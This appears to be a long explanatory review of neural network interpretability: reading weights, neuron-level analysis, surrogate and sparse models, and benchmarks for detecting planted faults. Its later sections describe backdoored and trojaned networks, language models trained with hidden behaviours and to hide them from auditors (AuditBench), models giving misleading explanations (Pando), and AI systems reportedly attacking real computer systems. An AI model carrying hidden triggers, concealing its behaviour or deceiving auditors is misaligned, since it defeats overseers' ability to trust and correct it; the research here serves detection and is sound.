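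Researchers trained a language model to answer questions about another network's weights, such as whether the network had neurons that never turned on. The training data included about 4,400 networks with ten kinds of deliberate but harmless abnormality, but none with backdoors. The researchers then tested the model on 50 clean networks and 50 with a backdoor. They measured its success by AUROC, the probability that a random backdoored network is rated more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. The model scored 0.93 on a standard backdoor and 0.81 on a mixture of four types.

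| Type of backdoor | Language model | Best hand-designed statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger at the first position | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Trained to evade weight statistics | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Trigger at the last position | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Much weaker training signal | 0.77 | 0.45 |

The hand-designed statistic worked well on the backdoors it suited but did no better than guessing on the others. The language model was more consistent, but catching 94 percent of the standard backdoors meant also flagging 20 percent of the clean networks.

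*Weight Oracles* concludes that the model recognises statistical signs that tend to accompany a backdoor. The model does not seem to work out what a network computes, since starting from the model that had learned to simulate networks lowered the score on the mixture from 0.81 to 0.73. Recognising these signs could help decide which networks to examine more closely, but it does not explain how the output depends on the input. The approach would also need to compress the weights to work on networks with more than a few million parameters.

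General-purpose language models may need no special training to read weights. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a report by Takehi and colleagues that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can read and edit weights directly. According to the report, GPT-6 Astra could name the game a small network had learned to play, and it raised a language model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9 to 48.1 percent by editing 0.016 percent of that model's weights.

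Ahmed tested a different model, Claude Opus 5.5, on image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters. Claude saw all the weights as text but could not run code. It correctly inferred that one network had stopped training after about three steps. It also recognised a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, and found the pattern in the last layer that separates vehicles from animals.

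Ahmed then reordered the network's outputs without changing what it computed. Claude still found the two groups at their new positions, but it named the classes in each group according to the usual CIFAR-10 order, so every name was wrong. It also mistook an almost perfect classifier of satellite pictures for a classifier of animal photographs. Given scrambled weights, its best guess was still CIFAR-10, though with only 45 percent confidence. Claude did the arithmetic accurately but took the meanings of the outputs from its memory of familiar datasets.

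Most of these results come from single runs. The experiment does not refute the results for GPT-6 Astra. In the game task, GPT-6 Astra had been told what each input channel represented, while Claude had been told only that the channels were red, green and blue. The comparison suggests that weights alone may not determine what a network's inputs and outputs mean, however well a model can read the weights.

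### Do single neurons have one main job?

Virtual weights between transcoder features describe a substitute for the network. Researchers use the substitute because many neurons in the original respond to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If most neurons responded to only one kind of thing, analysts could read the network's own weights instead.

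Several studies from late 2026 argue that individual neurons can be interpreted. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* revisited Inception V1, the image classifier that provided much of the early evidence for mixed neurons. Almost no neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. After improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent were. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, also argues that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

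Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that neurons in language models are mostly inactive, and that short descriptions fit them and help predict when they fire. In one test, removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9 percent, according to a summary by testingthewaters (2026) in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. testingthewaters also points out that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate problems in situations unlike the training data. A description that predicts a neuron's behaviour on ordinary text may not be reliable in those situations.

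Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. A neuron always adds the same vector, multiplied by its activation. One neuron in a Llama model is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it promotes the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time about 1 percent of the time or less. This doesn't show that each neuron contributes only one concept, since a neuron could contribute different concepts on different occasions.

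Comparing the weights of two versions of a network may be easier than reading one from scratch. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

Neurons that were easy to interpret would remove the need for a substitute, but not the interference. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is misleading even though tokens are unambiguous units, because 4,096 tokens have to be represented in a residual stream of 256 numbers. Many connections between neurons pass through the same kind of bottleneck.

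### Anthropic's change of priorities

On December 3, 2026, Anthropic announced that its interpretability team had moved away from trying to explain networks completely. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main aim had been to break models down into interpretable components and describe how the components interact. The team now concentrates on research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Smith and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

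Lindsey gives mostly practical reasons. AI systems have taken unwanted actions, including attacks on real computer systems, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their output may reveal less. Neither reason implies that a complete description is impossible, but the team now favours methods that examine a model's activations while it works on a particular task. These methods are closer to explaining single cases than to reading a whole network from its weights.

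## Can a network be replaced by, or trained as, a model that can be read as a whole?

If a network is too complicated to read, an analyst can train a simpler model to copy it and read the copy. The survey *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020) calls this model distillation. A transparent model g learns from the outputs of a network f until g(x) ≈ f(x). A copy meant to cover all inputs is a global surrogate, and its fidelity is how closely its outputs match the network's. Researchers can instead train a readable model from the start.

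### Copying a network into a decision tree

A decision tree asks a series of questions about an input, such as whether income is above $40,000, and each path through the questions ends in an answer. Ordinary tree-building algorithms run short of data, because every question splits the training cases and the last questions may rest on only a few of them. In 1996, Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, presented TREPAN, which avoids this problem by having the network label as many artificial cases as the tree needs. It works as follows:

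1. Label the training cases with the network's outputs, and start with a tree that has no questions.
2. Find the end point where a new question could help most. This is the one with the highest value of reach × (1 - fidelity), where reach is the share of cases that arrive there and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree and the network agree.
3. Generate artificial cases that satisfy all the conditions on the path to that point, until there are at least 1,000 cases in total. Choose the question that best separates the network's answers.
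4. Try to improve the question by turning it into an "m of n" question, such as whether at least two of three conditions hold.
5. Repeat until almost every end point has a single answer or the tree reaches a size limit, which was 15 questions in the experiments.

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on networks with at most one hidden layer of 40 units. In the table, accuracy is the percentage of test cases classified correctly, and fidelity is the percentage on which TREPAN's tree and the network agreed.

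| Dataset | Network accuracy | Accuracy of an ordinary tree | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.8 | 94.1 |
| Promoters (DNA) | 90.6 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 85.7 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 92.4 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 |

The trees were short, with 9 to 12 questions on average. On protein-coding DNA, the ordinary tree had 155 questions and TREPAN's had 10.

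The fidelity figures are less impressive than they look, because any two accurate models of the same task often agree. On the voting data, the ordinary tree must have agreed with the network on at least 81 percent of cases, even though it was trained without the network. On the promoter data, TREPAN's tree disagreed with the network on 14.3 percent of cases, more than the 9.4 percent that the network got wrong.

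TREPAN also draws the features of its artificial cases independently, except that they must meet the conditions on the path through the tree. As with permutation importance, this can produce impossible combinations of features, and the tree then partly describes how the network treats those combinations.

Trees suit some functions better than others. Suppose a network outputs 1 when min(x1, x2) is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A single TREPAN question, whether x1 and x2 are both above 0.5, describes this network exactly. But if the network outputs the minimum itself, no such tree can represent it exactly, because each condition compares one input with a fixed number. With 15 single-condition questions, a tree can divide the unit square into a 4 by 4 grid and give the average output in each cell. This captures 91 percent of the variance but doesn't show that the output is always the smaller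 input.

### Copying a network into an additive model

An additive model is a sum of single-feature functions:

g(x) = h_0 + h_1(x1) + h_2(x2) + … + h_n(xn)

A reader can plot each function as a curve. In *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) fitted the curves to minimise the average squared difference between the copy's output and the network's. They built the curves from many small decision trees or from splines, which are smooth curves made of polynomial pieces.

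For the minimum of two independent inputs, the best linear copy is 0.5x1 + 0.5x2 - 1/6. The best additive copy is the average output plus the centred partial dependence curves.

| Copy | Variance captured | Output at (0, 0) | Output at (0, 1) | Output at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 75% | -1/6 | 1/3 | 5/6 |
| Additive | 80% | -1/3 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Tree with 15 questions | 91% | 1/12 | 1/8 | 5/6 |
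| The minimum itself | 100% | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The linear copy makes the function look like an average of its inputs. The best linear copy of the maximum has the same coefficients and differs only in its constant, which is +1/6. The additive copy is more accurate on average than the linear one, but its errors at (0, 0) and (1, 1) are twice as large.

Tan and colleagues copied networks with two hidden layers of 512 units each, trained on five datasets. They compared their copies with three other additive descriptions. One adds up partial dependence curves, another averages SHAP values at each value of a feature, and the third does the same with gradient × input. The table shows the typical difference from the network's output (the root mean squared error), so lower is better. The units vary between datasets.

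| Dataset | Additive copy (trees) | Partial dependence | Averaged SHAP | Averaged gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 1.20 |
| Loan scores | 1.74 | 3.85 | 4.83 | 5.93 |
| Magic | 1.78 | 3.17 | 2.15 | 2.93 |
| Pneumonia | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| FICO credit | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

If the features were independent, partial dependence would give the best additive copy, so the large gap on loan scores probably comes from correlated features.

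The copies seem to describe the network and not only the data. When Tan and colleagues trained a small and a large network on the same artificial data, their copies had different curves. The small network had missed some details of the true function, and its copy missed them too.

On bike rentals, all four descriptions have the same weakness. The network's prediction error is 0.38, while the additive copy's is 0.98. On working days, demand peaks from 7 to 9 in the morning and from 5 to 7 in the evening, while at weekends it peaks around midday. An additive copy has only one curve for the time of day, so it blends the two patterns. Allowing functions of two features reduces the error to 0.60, but the reader then has to study surfaces as well as curves.

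### How a good average can hide a failure

Fidelity is an average over cases, so a copy can score well and still be wrong about a small group. The lending model uses postcode only for applicants under 21. If they make up 1 percent of the data, a copy that ignores postcode can agree with the model on at least 99 percent of applicants, and a regulator who read the copy would conclude that the model never uses postcode.

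Something similar happened with the FICO data, where the copy was closest to the network. One curve showed the network's output rising with the number of months since an applicant last opened an account, although credit experts expected it to fall. When Tan and colleagues checked this by changing the feature directly, the output rose for 70 percent of applicants. The copy had revealed a real problem, but its single rising curve misrepresents the other 30 percent.

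An analyst can look for such failures by measuring fidelity separately for each group that matters. This works only for groups that someone has thought of and that appear in the data.

### Neural additive models

When an additive model makes the decisions itself, its accuracy as a description of some other model is no longer a concern. *Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2021) gives each feature its own small neural network, trains the networks together, and adds up their outputs. Each network has only one input, so a plot of its output against that input shows everything it does, and the full set of plots describes the model exactly.

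Real data often contain sudden jumps, which ordinary ReLU networks tend to smooth over. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also used hidden units that multiply the input by e^w instead of w, where w is the learned weight. A small change in w can then make the curve much steeper.

They compared the models with ordinary networks on four datasets: deaths in intensive care (MIMIC-II), credit card fraud, California house prices and FICO credit scores. For the first two, the table gives a score from 0 to 1 for how well each model ranks cases, where higher is better. For the other two, it gives the prediction error, where lower is better.

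| Model | MIMIC-II | Fraud | House prices | FICO scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 0.791 | 0.975 | 0.728 | 4.344 |
| Neural additive model | 0.830 | 0.980 | 0.562 | 3.490 |
| Ordinary network | 0.832 | 0.978 | 0.492 | 3.324 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 0.844 | 0.981 | 0.532 | 3.345 |

The additive model was almost as accurate as the ordinary network on the medical and fraud data, but its error on house prices was 14 percent higher. Location probably explains much of this gap, because the effect of longitude on price depends on latitude, and a sum of separate curves cannot express that.

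A neural additive model trained on the minimum could capture at most 80 percent of the minimum's variance, the same limit as for an additive copy of a network. The copy's error misleads the reader about the network, whereas a reader can understand the neural additive model correctly even though its predictions are inaccurate.

Exact curves can still mislead a reader trying to learn about the data, because retraining can divide the effect of correlated features differently. Agarwal and colleagues train several models and overlay their curves to show where they disagree. The curves are also only as meaningful as the features, so the approach does not suit pixels or individual letters of DNA.

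### Transformers with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) restricted the connections between units in language models instead of the combinations of features. They trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the share of weights they kept during training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so an analyst has much less to trace.

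To test whether this made the models easier to understand, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or part of the model, that can do the task alone. A pruning algorithm learned which nodes it could switch off while keeping the loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86 percent for the correct answer. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a single number that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Switching a node off means fixing it at its average value over the training text.

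The circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary ("dense") model that predicted text equally well. Deleting only a task's circuit severely damaged the model's performance on that task.

The clearest circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, closes a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In an early layer, one neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, while another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the quote detector to find the opening mark and copies the other neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. This mechanism is the same for every prompt in the task. In a post also called *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, leogao (2025) describes the circuits as "global rather than datapoint dependent".

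Another circuit shows that such an explanation can predict a model's mistakes. The task is to close a Python list with one bracket or, if it is a list within a list, with two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and a second head checks whether the average is above a threshold. Two open brackets in 20 tokens give the same average as one in 10, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way. The researchers also got the sparse model to close a simple list with two brackets by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before it.

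Finding these circuits still required examples of each task. Gao and colleagues think an analyst could trace the quotation circuit from the weights alone, because its four main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, 9 of which the circuit uses. Tracing the bracket circuit without examples would probably be difficult, because its channels have 283 connections and the parts omitted from the simplified description have another 1,217. The researchers chose three circuits to interpret by hand because those circuits looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

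If the total number of parameters stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes circuits smaller and predictions better. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run, partly because AI chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, so scattered zeros save little work. Gao and colleagues have not yet scaled beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable.

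### Do the circuits show what the model does?

A pruned circuit is a kind of surrogate and can have the same faults. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. But the pruning algorithm also found a circuit for a nonsense task, continuing with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95 percent accuracy, compared with about 10 for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". The algorithm had apparently assembled a mechanism that the full model does not use.

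Another test used prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the answer is "him". During pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing either the pronoun that matched the first name's gender or the one that didn't match the second's. When both names had the same gender, the full model was right 81 percent of the time, so it must mostly match the first name. Drori ran the pruning 100 times, and 77 runs produced a circuit that did well on the opposite-gender prompts. Many of these circuits were almost always wrong when the names had the same gender.

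Drori set inactive nodes to zero instead of their averages, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. The results cast doubt on the pruning method but do not show that sparse training fails. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not meet the strictest tests of faithfulness. Their successful predictions about long lists are better evidence than a low loss, because they concern the full model's behavior on inputs that were not used in pruning.

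### When does a single weight matter?

Circuits start from a task that someone has chosen. In July 2026, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, started from individual weights and asked when each one matters, across all of the training text. Their automated method has four steps:

1. Set one weight to zero and measure how much the model's prediction changes at each position in a large body of text.
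2. Collect the positions that account for 90 percent of the total change, and show them to a language model with eight tokens of context on either side.
3. Have the language model write up to 100 short Python programs, each of which answers "yes" or "no" to whether the weight matters at a given position.
4. Score each program, keep the best one, and test it on new text.

To score a program p, the researchers keep the weight switched on only where p answers "yes" and measure the model's loss, L_p. With L_0 for the loss of the intact model and L_off for the loss with the weight at zero everywhere,

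recovery = 1 - (L_p - L_0) / (L_off - L_0)

The inverse is the same quantity with the weight switched on only where p outputs "no". The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 - inverse. A program passes if it scores at least 0.75 and outputs "yes" at no more than half of all positions. Without the limit on "yes" outputs, a program that always output "yes" would get a perfect score.

The network x1 - ReLU(x1 - x2) computes the minimum of x1 and x2. Setting the weight on the ReLU's output to zero leaves x1, which is wrong exactly when x1 is larger than x2, so the program "x1 > x2" has a recovery of 1, an inverse of 0 and a score of 1. The same program gets the same score for the corresponding weight in x2 + ReLU(x1 - x2), which computes the maximum. The program correctly describes when the weight matters in each network, but not what the weight does.

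The researchers sampled nonzero weights from the MLP layers of four models. The table's last column counts only weights whose programs passed reliably on average over ten further text samples.

| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on new text | Passed reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model from Drori | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
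| Dense model from Drori | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

(The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31 percent for sparse models, which does not match the last column.)

Sparse training clearly helps, since Drori's two models have the same architecture and differ mainly in sparsity. The exact percentages are less certain, because using a different language model to write the programs changed the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points. The order of the four models stayed the same, however. Even in the best model, most nonzero weights have no reliable description.

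Some of them may need a richer kind of program. One weight, for example, keeps the model from closing a string too early. Programs given only the current token scored at most -0.98 for this weight, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. When the programs were also given the preceding tokens, the best score rose to 0.83.

Descriptions of weights can also be more detailed than descriptions of neurons. One neuron in the OpenAI model seems to detect numbers, but its nine input weights matter in different cases, including numbers with one, two and three digits. An auditor might need such descriptions most for text unlike the training data, but the researchers did not test whether they hold there.

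### Should networks be built to be readable?

Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, argue that an explanation should be part of how a model reaches its prediction, and that explanations produced afterwards may be mere rationalisations. They propose networks of the form

y = a + π_1(x) z_1 + … + π_n(x) z_n

where the z_i are features that people can understand, such as pixels, and a neural network computes the coefficients π_i(x) separately for each input. In their tests on images, these networks located relevant pixels about as well as Grad-CAM without losing accuracy.

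This makes the explanation of each prediction exact, but not the whole model readable. For the minimum of x1 and x2, the coefficients would be (1, 0) when x1 is smaller and (0, 1) when x2 is. The rule for switching between them is inside the network that computes the coefficients.

The case for a fully readable model is strongest for decisions based on tables of data, such as those in lending or intensive care. An additive model may be nearly as accurate as a network on such data, and anyone can check its curves before it is used. Where it is less accurate, people choosing a model have to weigh the lost accuracy against the risk of misunderstanding a more accurate one.

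The usual objection to readable language models is that they are far less capable than the ones people use. Gao and colleagues agree that weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones. *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a post about the same research, says that sparsity comes at "a terrible cost" and calls the need to train a new model a downside. Studying small sparse models could still help if larger dense models use similar mechanisms, and the shared failure on long lists suggests they sometimes do.

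Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's at every layer. In the sparse model, they changed the signal for a double quotation mark to that for a single one, then translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar change on another task had a weaker effect. Training a bridged model on a narrow but important behaviour, such as deception, might be feasible even for a very large network. But the sparse model would then be a surrogate again, and an auditor would need to know how well it matches the dense model in the rare cases where deception occurs.

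## Which kind of explanation finds faults planted in a network?

Most networks have no complete list of their faults, so nobody can say how many an explanation has missed. Researchers avoid this problem by planting a fault. They alter some of the training data, train the network, and confirm that it has learned the fault. Then they check whether an interpretability tool, or a person using one, can find it.

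The planted fault is usually a shortcut or a trojan. A shortcut is an irrelevant feature that accompanies one label in the training data, such as a hospital's tag on X-rays of young children. A trojan, or backdoor, is a wrong response to a rare trigger, such as the Nike logo in Akhtar and Jalwana's study.

A trojan in the minimum of two numbers shows why the choice of explanation might matter:

f(x1, x2) = min(x1, x2) + 100 × ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1.98)

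The added unit turns on only when both inputs are close to 1, and at (1, 1) it raises the output from 1 to 3. If both inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, the unit affects one case in 5,000. An analyst who explained 1,000 random cases with Integrated Gradients would have an 82 percent chance of seeing no affected case, and the trojan would not change the attributions for unaffected cases.

Activation maximisation needs no cases. Starting from (0.3, 0.8), it climbs to (1, 1) and finds the output of 3. But it can miss a trojan too. If the added term were 100 × ReLU(x2 - x1 - 0.98), the output would be 2 at (0, 1), but a climb from the same start would still end at (1, 1), where the output is only 1.

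### Trojans in an image classifier

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Four of the triggers are small patches, such as a smiley emoji that makes the network classify an image as a bullfrog. Four are styles, such as a jellybean texture applied to the whole picture. The other four are ordinary objects, such as a fork, which makes the network classify an image as a cicada. Planting each patch or style trojan required altering about one training image in 3,000, and the network's accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

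The researchers gave 16 attribution methods images that contained a patch trigger, which someone looking for an unknown trojan would not have. They measured how closely each heatmap matched the patch's true position, pixel by pixel. For comparison, they used an edge detector, which ignores the network. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records the change in output, consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods did modestly better on average, and the remaining ten, including Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, did not.

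This measure may underrate some methods. It compares each heatmap with a solid square, so a method that gives large positive and negative scores to neighbouring pixels in the patch does badly, even if a person would spot the patch at once. Occlusion tends to produce solid blocks, which match the square more closely.

Nine methods synthesised inputs without using any images of the trigger. For each method, 100 people looked at ten synthesised pictures per trojan and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time. With the best method, people were right 49 percent of the time. Activation maximisation was among the best or the worst methods, depending on how it represented the image mathematically. Pictures synthesised for the output unit of the affected class helped more than those for hidden units. No method generally succeeded in revealing the styles.

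These results do not establish that synthesis beats attribution, because one test scored heatmaps on four patches and the other scored people on all 12 trojans. The synthesis methods also had help, since the researchers specified which of the 1,000 classes to examine and the people taking the quiz only had to recognise the trigger in a short list.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) later removed the list and asked entrants to name four secret triggers, which were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two of the five entries named all four, two named three, and one named only the spoon. Both entries that named all four compared the trojaned network with a clean one, which an auditor often doesn't have. One of them used TextCAVs, a version of TCAV that turns any word into a concept vector, so an analyst can test many words without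 collecting example images. This entry looked for words that mattered to the trojaned network but not to the clean one.

TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence community, studied both synthesis and statistics computed from weights. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report that weight analysis is fast and works best on small networks, if the analyst has reference networks, but works much less well on large ones. Trigger inversion, which works backwards from the output to reconstruct the trigger, takes far more computation but was "arguably the most successful approach", especially as the networks grew.

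Neither approach has transferred well to language models, which have an enormous number of possible triggers. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a competition to recover planted triggers from the outputs they produce. The best entries had a recall of about 0.16, roughly what random sampling of similar sentences achieves. The search also turned up unintended triggers, which were hard to distinguish from the planted ones.

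### Suspected and unsuspected shortcuts

Finding a fault with attributions is easier when the fault is visible in every image. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network on images of birds in front of skies and dogs in front of bamboo. The network classified backgrounds without animals at 97 percent accuracy, and the attribution methods they tested highlighted the background.

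People did not always use this information. In the same study, 54 participants rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a classifier for sale. With gradient maps, the median rating was 4 for a sound network and 2 for one with the background shortcut. With Integrated Gradients, the median was 3 for both.

Two years later, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help people who do not know what to look for, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and linked one class in each dataset to a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm that a network had learned to rely on this signal, they added it to images from other classes. In networks they counted as faulty, this moved more than 85 percent of the images into the linked class, compared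 with less than 10 percent in sound networks.

An analyst who suspects that a network relies on the tag can look at attributions for images that contain it. The table shows how similar these attributions were to an ideal map that highlights only the tag, where 1 means identical. The first number in each cell is for a network that relies on the tag, and the second is for one that does not.

| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
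|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad (averaged gradients) | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The attributions highlight the tag, but they often highlight it almost as much in a network that ignores it. For the dogs, the plain gradient even matched the ideal map better in the sound network. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence of a fault. A much better test is to add or remove the tag and check the prediction, as the researchers did to confirm the shortcut.

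An analyst who does not suspect the tag may have only images without it. On these images, the Integrated Gradients maps for the faulty and sound networks had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on the paper's own scale. However, Woerl and colleagues found that maps also differ between equally good networks, and no map can highlight a tag that is not in the image.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that had learned to rely on a patch and misclassified a picture of a sheep that did not contain the patch. Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep. The researchers found the cause only by tracing the prediction back to influential training images and the regions within them.

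Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate networks with the help of SmoothGrad, TCAV or a ranking of influential training images. People who had not been warned about shortcuts gave a faulty network a median rating of 3 out of 5 with each kind of explanation, so no explanation led them to clearly reject it. Of those who had been warned, only TCAV users rejected it, with a median of 2. The warning may have helped them because TCAV tests a concept the user has named. Neither attributions nor TCAV reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers tested for it.

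*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may help detect unknown shortcuts. However, it also evaluates these explanations by comparing networks with and without the shortcut, whereas an auditor may have only one network.

Combining attributions over many images can reveal a shortcut before it has much effect on accuracy. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) trained classifiers to tell horses from zebras, with a watermark on a varying share of the training images. When 25 percent of the training images had the watermark, accuracy differed by only 3.6 percent between test images with and without it, but the watermark already ranked about 2.3 on average in importance among 12 parts of the image. This still tested for a suspected fault, because the researchers had listed the watermark as one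 of the 12 parts and put it on every image they explained.

### Hidden rules and behaviours in language models

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) trained 720 small language models to make yes/no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by following hidden rules. Each case listed ten facts, and the rule used between one and four of them. Some models also learned to explain their decisions truthfully, and others to give misleading explanations. An investigating language model saw ten cases with their decisions and one tool's output for them, then predicted the trained model's decisions in 90 other cases. The table shows the percentage it predicted correctly.

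| Extra information | Models without explanations | Truthful models | Misleading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching (a refined gradient method) | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Only the gradient methods helped consistently. Their scores depended strongly on whether a fact was part of the rule, whereas scores from the logit lens, a tool that translates internal signals into words, depended mostly on which fact was being scored. But the gains were small. A simple program that searched for decision trees consistent with the ten cases, without examining the model's interior, was right 78.5 percent of the time for the misleading models, almost as often as relevance patching. The program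 did have the advantage of assuming that the rule was a tree. The test also suits attributions because every case contains all ten facts, so the relevant ones are always present, while a trojan's trigger would usually be missing.

Hidden behaviours that appear only in certain conversations are a harder test. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, in 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B and trained the models not to confess. An investigating model could chat with each one and then make ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With chat alone, one of the guesses was correct in 35.5 percent of runs.

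The most effective tool raised the success rate to 58.0 percent without looking inside the network. It used another language model to write many varied texts for the target to continue. Tools that read or altered internal signals raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the models that were easiest to audit. On models with stronger training against confessing, these tools lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points, partly because noisy results can distract the investigator.

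One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. The investigator rarely found this behaviour by chatting, and no internal tool helped. The investigator did find it in 29 of 32 runs on two of the models when a tool made the target write the user's messages as well as its own. The target generated messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the trigger. This resembles input synthesis for images because in both cases the network helps produce an input the investigator did not have.

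The sparse autoencoders and circuit tracers in *Pando* and *AuditBench* analyse activity on particular prompts. Neither benchmark tests a description read from the weights alone, so neither directly compares explanations of single predictions with descriptions of whole models.

### Are planted faults realistic?

The main objection to all these tests is that planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that planting a trojan tends to create an unusually strong link between the trigger and the response. A tool that finds these strong links might miss a weaker one that arose by accident.

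Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence for this concern in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, in small language models, and adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. They then tried to identify the habits with activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's internal signals. The oracles' average success rate was 41.1 percent. It was only 16.3 percent for models that had learned a habit by imitating another model's answers, and 10.8 percent when the researchers had worked the habit into the model's original training data, which is closer to how a natural fault might arise.

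Planting can also make a fault harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that many models with planted behaviours had lost some of their general abilities. They retrained 80 of the *Pando* models with a gentler method. The logit lens tended to improve most at recovering the hidden rule in the models that had regained the most general ability.

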